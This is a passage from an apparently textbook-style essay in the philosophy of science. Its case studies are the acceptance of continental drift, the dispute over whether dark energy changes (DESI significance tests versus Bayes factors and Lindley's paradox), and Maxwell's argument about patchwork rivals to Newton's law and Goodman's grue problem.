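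Still, geologists often accept that something happened before they know why. Coleman found fault with every existing explanation of the ice ages without doubting that there had been ice. Van der Gracht reminded the symposium that geologists had once denied that great sheets of rock could slide over one another in the Alps. They now accepted the sliding, although its mechanism was still almost as much of a riddle. A missing mechanism also can't explain why the reaction to drift was more hostile in America than in Europe, since physicists everywhere knew the same forces. It is a good explanation of why many people doubted drift, but Oreskes's explanation better accounts for why Americans thought drift wasn't even respectable.

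In 1933 Schuchert and Willis proposed instead that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and then sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. The proposal was plainly ad hoc, but it satisfied most American geologists for two decades.

### Magnetic rocks and a striped sea floor

The debate reopened in the 1950s because of magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which is level at the equator and vertical at the poles. If the field behaves on average like that of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, the tilt I of a rock's magnetism gives the latitude λ at which it formed:

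tan I = 2 tan λ

A tilt of 30 degrees means that the rock formed about 16 degrees from the equator, wherever it is now.

British physicists found that the magnetism in old British rocks had the wrong tilt for Britain's present position. Either Britain had moved or the pole had, and rocks from one continent could not show which. Keith Runcorn at first preferred the explanation that the pole had moved. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* recounts that his group then traced the pole's path from North American rocks and got a different path from the European one. The Earth can't have had two north poles, but the two paths agree if North America and Europe were once joined. Runcorn changed his mind, but few others did, because most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to judge the result.

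Meanwhile Harry Hess of Princeton had revived Holmes's currents in a new form. In a 1962 paper that he called "an essay in geopoetry", he proposed that new ocean floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, moves outwards and sinks back at the trenches, so the continents ride along and don't have to plough through anything.

Geophysicists had also found that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so that a compass would point south. In September 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, combined the two ideas. Lawrence Morley did the same independently in Canada. If new seafloor records the field as it cools, and the field keeps reversing, the seafloor should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge. If the seafloor also spreads equally fast on both sides, the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other.

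The test became much more precise once others had dated the reversals from lava on land. The research ship *Eltanin* crossed the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica in 1965, and Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published four of its magnetic profiles in December 1966. The best of these, *Eltanin*-19, was so symmetrical that its two halves almost matched when folded together at the ridge. The stripes fitted the dated reversals of the last 3.4 million years if the floor moved away from the ridge at about 4.5 centimetres a year. At the Reykjanes Ridge, south of Iceland, the stripes fitted the same dates if the speed was about 1 centimetre a year. The table shows where the magnetism of the stripes should then reverse.

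| Reversal (million years ago) | Distance from the Pacific ridge (km) | Distance from the Reykjanes Ridge (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 113 | 25 |
| 3.4 | 153 | 34 |

The only adjustable number for each ridge is its spreading speed. Once the first stripe has fixed that number, the positions of all the other stripes, on both sides of the ridge, are predictions. Nobody had built drift theory to fit these stripes, so they could count as the stronger kind of support that Worrall describes.

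### Ten earthquakes

The second test concerned the long cracks that cut across the ridges. If a ridge runs north to south and its southern half lies 100 kilometres further east across an east–west crack, the obvious explanation is that the ridge was once straight and the southern side slid east. An earthquake on the crack would then continue that motion.

In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out that spreading implies the reverse. Between the two halves of the ridge, the floor just north of the crack is moving east, away from the northern half, and the floor just south of it is moving west, away from the southern half. So the southern side should slip west in an earthquake. Wilson called these cracks transform faults. Beyond the ends of the ridge segments, both sides of the crack move the same way, so there should be few earthquakes.

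Lynn Sykes, a seismologist in New York, could check this because a new worldwide network of seismographs recorded which way the ground first moved in distant earthquakes. In 1967 he published results for 17 earthquakes on the ridges and their extensions. Ten had occurred on cracks of this kind, and all ten had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted. If each had been equally likely to slip either way, the chance of all ten matching his prediction would have been 1 in 1,024.

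On 11 and 12 November 1966, almost exactly forty years after van der Gracht's symposium, supporters and opponents of drift met in New York again. Eos (2016) calls the meeting crucial. Within two years, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, had independently described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates that rotate on a sphere. In *The Validation of Continental Drift*, Stephen Jay Gould remembers a professor who converted around this time and spent his remaining years happily redoing his life's work.

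### Different standards or different starting points?

In *Dominance and the disunity of method*, Rachel and Larry Laudan (1989) use this history to argue that scientists can agree about a theory without sharing standards. On their account, geologists accepted drift at different times because their standards differed. Some accepted it because it explained many kinds of fact, while others waited for a surprising prediction to come true. Geologists eventually agreed because drift became dominant, meaning better than its rivals by every standard in use. The variety of standards was also useful, since geologists with one standard could develop the theory while those with another still rejected it.

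The dates roughly fit this. Du Toit was convinced in the 1920s by the range of evidence, Runcorn in the 1950s by the paths of the pole, and most Americans only by the stripes and earthquakes. But Kaiser (1993), in *Philosophers Adrift?*, denies that the episode is an example of the Laudans' model and thinks that a closer look at the history weakens it. The date when geologists accepted drift also doesn't establish what standard they applied, since those who ignored Runcorn's result may not have understood it.

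Alternatively, the geologists may have had the same standard but different priors. Longwell said in 1928 that geologists should test drift "with exceptional severity", because accepting it would mean discarding so much else. Suppose each of Sykes's ten earthquakes has a 95 per cent chance of slipping the right way if drift is true, and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. If all ten do, the Bayes factor is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. Somebody who began with a probability of 0.05 for drift would end at 0.97, but somebody who began at 0.001 would reach only 0.38 and would sensibly wait for more evidence. To tell this explanation from the Laudans', historians need to know what geologists demanded of a theory before they changed their minds. Oreskes has such evidence for the Americans of the 1920s, and it supports the Laudans, because Reid objected to the order of reasoning and not to drift's improbability.

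Kuhn also allows that people can share standards and still disagree. In a 1973 lecture he listed five values that nearly all scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these values guide a choice without dictating it, because people interpret them differently and give them different weights. In 1930, drift did well on some of these values and badly on others. It had far more scope than its rivals, and du Toit found it very fruitful. But Wegener's figure for Greenland was very inaccurate, and drift was inconsistent with Pratt's isostasy. Drift was simpler than a collection of vanished land bridges, unless one counted the unknown forces needed to move the continents. *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* reaches a similar result by another method, finding that Wegener's ideas were coherent from his own point of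 view but conflicted with much that his opponents thought they knew.

Kuhn did not conclude that such choices are arbitrary. *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* quotes him as saying that he had never doubted that successive theories could be compared. He also saw an advantage in disagreement. If every scientist applied the same rule in the same way, they would all abandon an old theory at once or all refuse to look at a new one, and nobody would do the work of finding out which was better.

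Pellegrini (2023) goes further and attributes the end of the controversy to a change in geologists' style of thought. Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja had defended the more usual view, that evidence and problem-solving settled it. Pellegrini's reply, *We are All Rationalists, but it is not Enough*, argues that good reasons alone don't explain why a community accepts a theory. This is true of the 1920s, when good evidence from ancient climates persuaded few Americans. But in 1966 people with very different habits of thought changed their minds within months of seeing the same profiles, which makes the argument harder to believe for that period.

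### Working on drift before believing it

Much of the argument in 1926 was at cross purposes, because van der Gracht asked his colleagues to pursue, or work on, drift and most of them replied that nobody had proved it. Philosophers have since proposed separate tests for whether an idea is worth pursuing. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several, including how fast the idea is solving problems, which Larry Laudan suggested in 1977, and whether it might one day form a coherent whole. By most of these tests, drift was worth pursuing in 1926. It is much less clear whether anyone should have accepted it then, and the five accounts of method differ on this.

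Inductivists explain this case badly if they care whether the observations or the hypothesis came first. Vine and Matthews guessed at a cause and deduced the phenomena from it, which Reid said one shouldn't do, and this won over the Americans. An inductivist who asks only for strong support can accept drift in 1967, or perhaps earlier on du Toit's evidence. For this inductivist, Chamberlin's method is a rule for how to pursue hypotheses, which seems to be how he meant it.

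For positivists, a theory is worth pursuing only if observation could bear on it. The palaeontologist Edward Berry used a rule like this against Wegener in 1928, when he compared discussing the Earth's interior without more facts to seeking a scientific proof of life after death. He underestimated what would become observable, as Comte had with the stars. Seismographs and magnetometers supplied the facts within forty years. A positivist who refused to believe that continents move until someone measured the movement directly would have had to wait until the 1980s, when radio telescopes and lasers made this possible.

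The conventionalist's rule applies well to Runcorn's first results. With rocks from only one continent, geologists could say that the pole had moved or that the continent had moved, whichever was more convenient, because both described the same relative motion. With rocks from two continents they could no longer choose freely, because no single path for the pole fitted both. But convenience is a poor guide to which hypotheses to pursue, since in 1926 it favoured fixed continents, a much more convenient assumption for geologists making maps.

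Hypothetico-deductivists best explain the events of 1966 and 1967, since two risky predictions came true and opinion changed soon afterwards. They also give the clearest advice about which ideas to pursue, namely bold ones that can be tested. They find it harder to explain why it was reasonable for du Toit and Runcorn to accept drift earlier, when it had mostly explained known facts.

Bayesians can say that du Toit, Runcorn and the late converts all responded sensibly to the evidence they had and understood. To say when a theory is worth pursuing, they need more than probabilities. Suppose a geophysicist in 1963 gave drift one chance in twenty, thought that testing it would take a month, and reckoned that a success would be worth a hundred months of ordinary work. The test would be worth five months of ordinary work on average and take only one. Bayes' theorem can help estimate the chance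 of success, but the value of a success is a judgement about what is worth knowing. The test could be that quick because the US Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, for military reasons, and much of the magnetic data had already been collected.

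## Dark energy: when two statistical methods read the same data differently

Cosmologists still disagree about whether dark energy changes over time, even though they share almost all their measurements, whereas most geologists stopped arguing about continental drift within a couple of years of seeing the *Eltanin* profiles. Part of the dispute is about instruments, as it was with the atomic weight of chlorine. The rest is about statistics. A significance test counts fairly strongly against the standard theory, but a Bayesian comparison of much the same data often doesn't.

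In early 1998, two teams announced that exploding stars seemed to be racing away from us, pushed by some unknown repulsion (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The expansion of the universe was speeding up. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy, and according to Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), it makes up about 68 per cent of the matter and energy in the universe. In the standard theory, ΛCDM (CDM stands for cold dark matter), dark energy is a cosmological constant, Λ, so each cubic metre of space always contains the same amount of it.

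Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density never changes. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if w is below −1, it grows denser. To test whether w changes, they usually write

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. The formula is a convenient approximation and makes no claim about what dark energy is.

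### Measuring the expansion

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, measures how far the expansion of space has stretched the light of millions of galaxies. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) describes how these measurements give astronomers a standard distance to use as a ruler. Sound waves crossed the hot gas of the early universe and stopped when atoms formed. As a result, pairs of galaxies are slightly more likely to be about 490 million light-years apart than they would be by chance, a pattern astronomers can detect only across millions of pairs. They measure how large this distance looks in different periods to work out how fast the universe was expanding.

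Cosmologists combine DESI's map with the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled freely since those first atoms formed. The same sound waves left a pattern in this light, which helps fix the ruler's true length. Cosmologists also use Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose peak brightness is nearly the same after some corrections, so a fainter one is further away. Supernovae are most useful for the last few billion years, where DESI has few measurements.

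In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (March 2025) analysed more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. They expressed the evidence against constant dark energy in sigmas, or standard deviations of a bell curve. A chance error reaches 3 sigma about once in 370 times, and 4 sigma about once in 16,000. DESI's data gave only 1.7 sigma by themselves and 3.1 when combined with microwave background data. Adding supernovae gave 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2, depending on which of three collections they used.

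### Recalibrating the supernovae

Different telescopes observed the nearby and the distant supernovae, so a mismatch between their brightness scales can look like a change in dark energy. The cosmologist George Efstathiou pointed out in 2024 that the scales had to agree to about 0.01 magnitude, or 1 per cent in brightness. He compared supernovae that appeared in two of the collections and found a discrepancy of 0.04 magnitude between the near and far ones. Members of the Dark Energy Survey, whose collection had given 4.2 sigma, replied that better modelling and different corrections for missed supernovae explained the discrepancy.

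They also rechecked their calibration. Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, used new observations of white dwarf stars to match the telescopes' measurements to one another, and replaced an approximate formula for dust with the exact one. With the recalibrated supernovae and some additional microwave data, the significance fell from 4.2 sigma to 3.2.

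The results from the other two supernova collections also changed. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team had remeasured the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies, because the mass affects the brightness correction. This raised one result and lowered the other. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, July 2026) added a more precise measurement of the expansion about 11 billion years ago, based on how hydrogen absorbs the light of quasars. The table shows the evidence against a cosmological constant in sigmas, always with the DESI and microwave background data included.

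| Supernova collection | March 2025 | After the corrections | With DESI's July 2026 measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Union3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Without any supernovae, the July figure is 2.7 sigma. In September, Camilleri and colleagues merged the first and third collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and got 3.3 or 3.1 sigma, depending on how they chose the best fit. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Wong (2026) combined DESI and supernova data with observations of eleven quasars whose light reaches us by several routes, and found evidence against constant dark energy at 2.3 to 2.5 sigma.

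The three collections now agree much better than they did in 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement among Perrin's thirteen values, because the collections share many supernovae and every figure in the table depends on the same DESI map.

In the best fit to all the data, w₀ is about −0.82 and wₐ about −0.65. If these values are right, dark energy grew denser until the universe was roughly 70 per cent of its present size and has been thinning out since.

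### What a significance test measures

Significance tests, like the earlier one for a fair coin, adapt the hypothetico-deductive method to theories that predict only probabilities. Ronald Fisher, who popularized these tests in the 1920s, said that when a result is very improbable under a hypothesis, either something rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. The first possibility doesn't arise when a theory makes a definite prediction that fails.

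For dark energy, the test compares two fits. Cosmologists first find the version of ΛCDM that comes closest to the data and add up the squares of its misses, each measured in units of the expected error. They then do the same while letting w₀ and wₐ vary. The second fit can't be worse, since it includes the first as a special case. If dark energy is constant, chance alone will reduce the total by 2 on average, one for each extra parameter, and the probability of a reduction of at least D is

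p = exp(−D/2)

For the 2025 combination of DESI and microwave background data, D was 12.5, so p was 0.0019, or about 1 in 520, which is equivalent to 3.1 sigma. For the July 2026 combination with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, D is 12.9 and p is about 1 in 630.

The formula for p is an approximation. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, checked it for DESI's data alone by simulating a million sets of measurements in a universe with constant dark energy. The simulations gave a p of 0.066 and the formula gave 0.093, so the formula slightly understated the evidence against constant dark energy. Repeating the check with the microwave background included would take too much computing.

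Here p is the probability of data at least this discrepant if dark energy is constant, but people often take it for the probability that the result is a fluke. Efstathiou told Schilling that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, which is roughly the p of the original 4.2 sigma result. To get the probability that dark energy is constant, given the data, one also needs a prior.

Deborah Mayo, who wanted severe tests before anyone blamed an auxiliary assumption, thinks significance tests can provide them without priors. Suppose a parameter should be 0 and somebody measures it at 3 standard errors above 0. If the true value were 0 or less, the measurement would have been lower at least 99.9 per cent of the time, so the claim that the parameter is above 0 has passed a severe test. The claim that it is more than 2 standard errors above 0 has passed a less severe test, with a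 figure of 84 per cent. For the claim that it is more than 3 standard errors above 0, the figure is 50 per cent.

This approach also requires a check that the whole analysis wouldn't produce a false alarm. Camilleri and colleagues ran their analysis on 25 simulated sets of supernovae from a universe with constant dark energy. On average they recovered w to within 0.01, with an uncertainty of 0.03. They also hid the cosmological results from themselves until the analysis had passed checks set in advance. Afterwards they found several mistakes and omissions, but correcting these changed the results by at most 0.3 sigma.

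Even so, a severe test of whether dark energy is constant doesn't severely test the claim that it is changing in this particular way. Adame and colleagues could make the DESI data agree with the microwave background by leaving out one set of microwave measurements, although the result then disagreed with the supernovae. They also found a 2 sigma preference for slightly curved space with constant dark energy. Duhem's problem arises here again, and a larger number of sigmas doesn't solve it.

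### The Bayesian comparison

The theory of changing dark energy doesn't specify w₀ and wₐ, so to calculate its Bayes factor, a Bayesian has to choose a range of possible values and average the likelihood over them. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2025) uses the same ranges as DESI, from −3 to 1 for w₀ and from −3 to 2 for wₐ. Most of the values in these ranges fit the data very poorly, which lowers the average.

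The table gives their results, converted into Bayes factors, beside the significance levels. The last row uses Popovic and colleagues' 3.2 sigma, which is based on more microwave data than the Bayes factor is.

| Data | Sigmas against a constant | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 | 4.3 to 1 for a constant |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 | 1.8 to 1 for a constant |
| The same with Pantheon+ | 2.8 | 5.5 to 1 for a constant |
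| The same with Union3 | 3.8 | 3.9 to 1 for change |
| The same with the Dark Energy Survey, 2024 calibration | 4.2 | 28 to 1 for change |
| The same with the Dark Energy Survey, recalibrated | 3.2 | 1.3 to 1 for a constant |

In the second row, the best values of w₀ and wₐ make the data about 520 times as probable as a constant does. Averaging over their whole range divides this advantage by about 920.

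Ong and colleagues also looked for the source of the 28 to 1 preference for changing dark energy. They found that the original Dark Energy Survey supernovae disagreed with DESI by 2.95 sigma if dark energy was constant, and that letting it change removed most of the disagreement. After the recalibration, the disagreement under constant dark energy was only 1.96 sigma. They conclude that the strong preference for change came from the calibration. This explanation is convincing, but the significance test still gives about 3 sigma in favor of change with the corrected supernovae.

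Bayesian analyses also differ from one another. Popovic and colleagues used the recalibrated supernovae to calculate odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of dark energy that changes over time, and called this a weak preference. Ong and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and theirs to their own wider priors, the extra microwave data and some software settings. Camilleri and colleagues also report only a weak Bayesian preference for change in the merged collection.

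### Lindley's paradox

The two methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Dennis Lindley and Harold Jeffreys. It is easiest to see with a single new parameter. The old theory says that the parameter is exactly 0. The new theory allows other values, and we give them a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation k times the measurement error. If the measured value is z errors away from 0, the Bayes factor in favour of the new theory is

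B = exp[(z²/2) × k²/(1 + k²)] / √(1 + k²)

For a 3 sigma result, z = 3. If the prior is 10 times as wide as the error, the exponential is about 86 and the square root about 10, so B is 8.6. If the prior is 100 times as wide, the exponential rises only to 90 but the square root rises to 100, so B falls to 0.9.

| Width of the prior, in measurement errors | Bayes factor for a 3 sigma result |
|---|---|
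| 1 | 6.7 to 1 for the new parameter |
| 3 | 18 to 1 for the new parameter |
| 10 | 8.6 to 1 for the new parameter |
| 100 | 1.1 to 1 for the old theory |
| 1,000 | 11 to 1 for the old theory |

The significance test gives a p of 0.0027 in every row.

The last rows follow from what the new theory led us to expect. Its prior was 1,000 times as wide as the error, so we expected the parameter to be hundreds of errors from 0. A value only 3 errors away is surprising under the old theory, but even more surprising under the new one.

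More data make the disagreement worse if the number of sigmas stays the same. A hundred times as many measurements shrink the error to a tenth, so a prior that was 10 times as wide as the error becomes 100 times as wide. A 3 sigma result, which favoured the new parameter by 8.6 to 1 with the narrower ratio, then gives it no support.

### How wide should the prior be?

Bayesians take the paradox as a criticism of significance tests. A result can be improbable if dark energy is constant and just as improbable if it isn't, so a test based only on the first probability can't show which theory to prefer. They also want to penalize a theory for its flexibility. The significance test does penalize extra parameters, since a D of 12.5 would count as 3.5 sigma with one and counts as 3.1 with two. But the penalty is the same for a parameter that could take any value as for one that could vary only slightly.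 Ong and colleagues call the Bayesian penalty a useful safeguard because it means stronger data are needed before anyone claims a discovery.

Critics reply that the size of the penalty is arbitrary. No theory of dark energy implies that w₀ lies between −3 and 1, with every value in between equally likely. DESI's researchers needed some range to estimate w₀ and wₐ. Its width hardly affects those estimates as long as it includes all the values that fit, but it greatly affects a Bayes factor. If Ong and colleagues had halved both ranges, still including all those values, the average likelihood would have risen about fourfold, and the same data would have given about 3 to 1 for change instead of 1.3 to 1 for a constant.

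The general problem of priors is worse here than it was for chlorine, where better measurements could outweigh the chemists' starting opinions. More data don't remove the effect of the prior's width in the same way. The change from 1.3 to 1 in one direction to 3 to 1 in the other would be a factor of four however precise the measurements were. Better data can make that change unimportant only by producing a much larger Bayes factor.

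The critics are right about these particular ranges, and the Bayesians are right to penalize a theory that predicts almost anything. A physicist could derive a range from a specific theory of dark energy, which would make the penalty meaningful. But odds as close as 1.3 to 1 aren't evidence that dark energy is constant, because they show only that the present data don't settle the question for somebody with very vague expectations.

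### Gelman and Shalizi's alternative

Some Bayesians don't trust these comparisons either. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that the best Bayesian work is hypothetico-deductive, meaning that it tests models rather than updating the probabilities of rival theories. Good statisticians build a model, use Bayes' theorem to estimate its parameters, and then simulate data from the fitted model. If the simulated data look unlike the real data, they change the model.

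On this view, Bayes' theorem is a way of deducing consequences within a model, and the prior is one more assumption that a test can refute. Gelman and Shalizi see little point in calculating the probability that a model is true, because they expect all their models to be false in some respect. They also distrust Bayes factors, much as the critics above do, because the result can depend on features of the prior that the data hardly test.

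DESI's measurement of July 2026 allows a check of this kind. Adame and colleagues compared their new distances with each theory's predictions, based on fits to other data. The distances agreed very well with ΛCDM fitted to the microwave background. They differed by about 2 sigma from the prediction of changing dark energy fitted to the microwave background and DESI's earlier data. A difference of that size happens by chance about once in 20 times, so it doesn't refute changing dark energy, but this more flexible theory did worse than ΛCDM on a measurement that could have favoured it.

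Gelman and Shalizi's approach avoids the arbitrary penalty, and it suits a formula like the one for w, which nobody believes to be exactly true. But it does not settle how badly a model has to fail before scientists should replace it. Newcomb faced the same question when he found that Venus's orbit differed from the predicted orbit by three probable errors.

### What cosmologists have accepted so far

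Cosmologists still treat ΛCDM as the standard theory, and most of the dispute is about whether they have good enough reason to drop it. By a convention from particle physics, 3 sigma counts as evidence for something new, and 5 sigma, a chance of about 1 in 1.7 million, counts as a discovery. No combination of data has reached 5 sigma. The highest figure, 4.2, fell by one sigma when Popovic and colleagues corrected the calibration.

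The convention also makes Lindley's paradox much less of a problem. At 5 sigma, a prior 100 times as wide as the standard error gives a Bayes factor of about 2,700 to 1 for the new parameter, compared with roughly 1 to 1 at 3 sigma. Someone who waits for 5 sigma will therefore seldom have to choose between the two methods. Waiting does not protect against a calibration error, though, since a large enough one can produce any number of sigmas.

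Individual cosmologists have been less patient. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she is "very convinced" by DESI's result. She finds ΛCDM unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain why dark energy exists, and would be excited to see it ruled out. Much like Popper, she said that "you can only ever disprove a theory". Efstathiou puts the odds that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong at 50,000 to 1, which makes him more confident of that than the team is that its result isn't a fluke. With a prior that strong, even the 28 to 1 that Ong and colleagues got from the original supernovae would have changed his view little.

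Both camps are investigating whether dark energy changes over time, as van der Gracht wanted American geologists to investigate continental drift before they believed it. According to Quanta Magazine, the Dark Energy Survey's final results, released in 2026, don't quite fit ΛCDM either. The DESI analyses so far cover only the first three years of observations, and DESI's full map will contain almost 50 million galaxies.

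## Rivals to Newton's law that fit the data and are never considered

Cosmologists disagree about whether dark energy changes over time, but nobody on either side has suggested that it will stay constant until the end of 2050 and then vanish. That theory fits every DESI measurement exactly as well as ΛCDM does. Physicists ignore theories like this, and almost everyone would say they are right to. Nicholas Maxwell argues that standard empiricism can't explain why they are right, because the evidence doesn't count against such theories and standard empiricists aren't allowed to make any permanent assumption that would.

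### How to build a rival

Maxwell's main example is gravitation. Suppose that every body obeys Newton's law until the last moment of 2050, and that afterwards the force depends on the cube of the distance:

F = Gm₁m₂/d³

Every observation that fits Newton's law also fits this rival. But if d is in metres and G keeps the same numerical value, the change would make the Sun's pull on the Earth 150 billion times weaker, and the Earth would leave its orbit in almost a straight line.

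Anyone can build more rivals by changing the date or the exponent, or by making gravity repulsive. The exception doesn't have to involve a date. The inverse-cube law might hold only between pieces of pure gold heavier than 10,000 tons, drifting in a near vacuum. Or an often-repeated experiment, such as measuring the attraction between lead balls, might come out differently if somebody sprinkled 50 grams of gold dust around the apparatus, which presumably nobody has tried. Muller adds a rival in which gravity failed for a nanosecond at Easter in AD 37, in a marble-sized region of the Andromeda nebula.

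These rivals fit the data only as well as Newton's law, but others fit better. Newton's law doesn't predict everything, because some of its equations are too hard to solve, some observations seem to contradict it, and it doesn't cover subjects such as magnetism. A patchwork theory can match every known result if it uses Newton's law wherever the law succeeds and uses whatever regularities experimenters have found everywhere else.

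An astronomer in 1880 could have proposed that Newton's law holds except that Mercury's perihelion moves forward an extra 38 arcseconds a century. This would have fitted the observations better than Newton's law, and no search for Vulcan could have counted against it. Asaph Hall could have reconciled his new exponent with the evidence from the Moon by applying it only to Mercury, but he didn't suggest that.

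Maxwell argues that even a well-established theory has enough apparent failures to build a patchwork from, because experiments often clash with accepted theories at first. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann seemed to have refuted special relativity, and Robert Millikan threw out measurements of the electron's charge that disagreed with the value he thought correct. Physicists usually suspect the experiment in such cases, while the builder of a patchwork would add another exception.

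### Grue emeralds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem about ordinary words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the standard example. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two laws disagree about any emerald first examined after that date.

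The definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't, so Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding words whose definitions refer to particular times or places. Goodman answered by adding the word "bleen", for things that are examined before the date and found to be blue, and for green things that are not examined by then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "examined before the date and grue, or not examined by then and bleen", so in their language the definition of "green", not "grue", would mention a date.

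The same trick works on gravity. Let the "dist" between two bodies be their distance in metres until the end of 2050, and that distance to the power of 1.5 afterwards. Maxwell's rival becomes a single law for all time, F = Gm₁m₂/dist². In these terms, Newton's law changes in 2051, when the exponent drops from 2 to 4/3. Speakers of this language would also have to add a clause about 2050 to the law of springs, unless they kept a separate word for ordinary distance.

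Goodman proposed that we prefer words with a better record of use, which he called entrenchment. People have made many successful and unsuccessful predictions about green things and hardly any about grue ones, so we should prefer "green". This is probably an accurate account of how we choose. But whether a bridge will stand in 2051 depends on gravity, and the history of the word "distance" seems to have little to do with that. Goodman thought that nobody could give a deeper justification, and that we can only adjust our rules and our judgements about particular inferences until they agree, as he thought logicians do for deduction.

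### From rejection to assumption

Maxwell uses the patchwork rivals to argue against standard empiricism as follows:

1. For any accepted theory in physics, there are endless patchwork rivals that fit the evidence as well or better.
2. Physicists always reject these rivals, usually without considering them.
3. The evidence doesn't require this, and in the case of the better-fitting rivals it points the other way.
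4. People who always reject a certain kind of theory, whatever the evidence, are assuming that theories of that kind are false.
5. So physicists assume that nature isn't a patchwork, and they hold this assumption permanently and independently of evidence.

The conclusion contradicts standard empiricism. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Maxwell supports with an imaginary case. If physicists accepted only theories about atoms and rejected every theory about fields, even when the field theories had more empirical success, we would say that they were assuming the world to be made of atoms. Maxwell sees no relevant difference between these physicists and real ones, who accept only unified theories.

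He thinks physics has to make some such assumption, because without one, physicists would have more rivals than they could ever test. Muller shows that this is too strong, since the assumption speeds science up but science could survive without it. If physicists had agreed to accept the version of Newton's law with an exception for gold spheres, research would have continued much as before, with a few extra lines in the textbooks. They would, however, have to waste time meeting to choose an exception for every new theory. The easiest way to avoid those meetings is to always choose the version with no exceptions.

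### Aim-oriented empiricism

Maxwell doesn't want physicists to stop assuming that nature is unified. He wants them to state the assumption so that they can criticise and improve it. On his view, which he calls aim-oriented empiricism, physicists aim at truth that they presuppose to be unified, and they may be wrong about what form the unity takes. He therefore arranges the assumption in levels, with the safest at the top:

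| Level | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | We can learn enough about our surroundings to live | Permanent |
| 6 | We can learn how to improve our methods of learning | Permanent |
| 5 | The universe is comprehensible in some way, perhaps through laws, a purpose or the will of God | Open to revision |
| 4 | A unified pattern of physical law governs everything | Open to revision |
| 3 | The best current idea of that pattern, such as string theory | Probably false |
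| 2 | Accepted theories, now general relativity and the standard model of particle physics | Tested by experiment |
| 1 | Observations and experimental laws | Evidence |

Level 3 has changed most. Maxwell lists physicists' ideas about what the world is made of, from seventeenth-century corpuscles that push each other by contact, through point particles surrounded by forces, to fields and quantum strings. When a new idea leads to successful theories, physicists adopt it and change their methods to suit it. Since Einstein, for example, they have expected a new theory to obey certain symmetry principles.

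Maxwell's *Aim-Oriented Empiricism and the Metaphysics of Science* gives a practical argument for the permanent levels. It holds that there is no reason to think them true, but that accepting them can only help, because if we can't learn anything about our surroundings, we are lost whatever we assume.

Maxwell also has to say what "unified" means, since the "dist" example shows that rewording can make a patchwork look like a single law. He replies that unity depends on what a theory implies about the world, not on how it is written. If a theory's laws differ between N groups of possible phenomena, its degree of unity is N. A perfectly unified theory has N = 1, and the 2050 rival has N = 2. He also distinguishes six ways in which laws can differ. A change at a certain date is among the most serious. Having several kinds of force is less serious, so physicists accept it for now. This definition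 is useful, but Goodman could ask what makes a law "the same" before and after 2050, since speakers who think in terms of dist would say that the rival law is the one that stays the same.

The hierarchy also contains more than the argument supports. Physicists who refuse to consider laws about gold spheres may commit themselves to the view that nature has no gross exceptions of that sort, but their refusal doesn't commit them to a single unified theory of everything. Maxwell still regards level 4 as some of the most secure knowledge in physics, although today's accepted theories conflict with it because together they aren't unified. He chooses it because it has been so fruitful. But he admits that if physicists chose every level by its success, somebody could invent a patchwork hierarchy to go with a patchwork theory. Only the permanent levels can exclude that, and he argues in another book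 that they do. That argument needs to be strong, because we could live and go on learning in a universe where a few gold spheres behaved oddly.

### A principle of uniformity

Inductivists can answer, much as Mill did, that experience shows that nature follows the same laws at all times and places. This principle excludes the 2050 rival. But it is a claim about the world, so it fits standard empiricism only if good evidence supports it.

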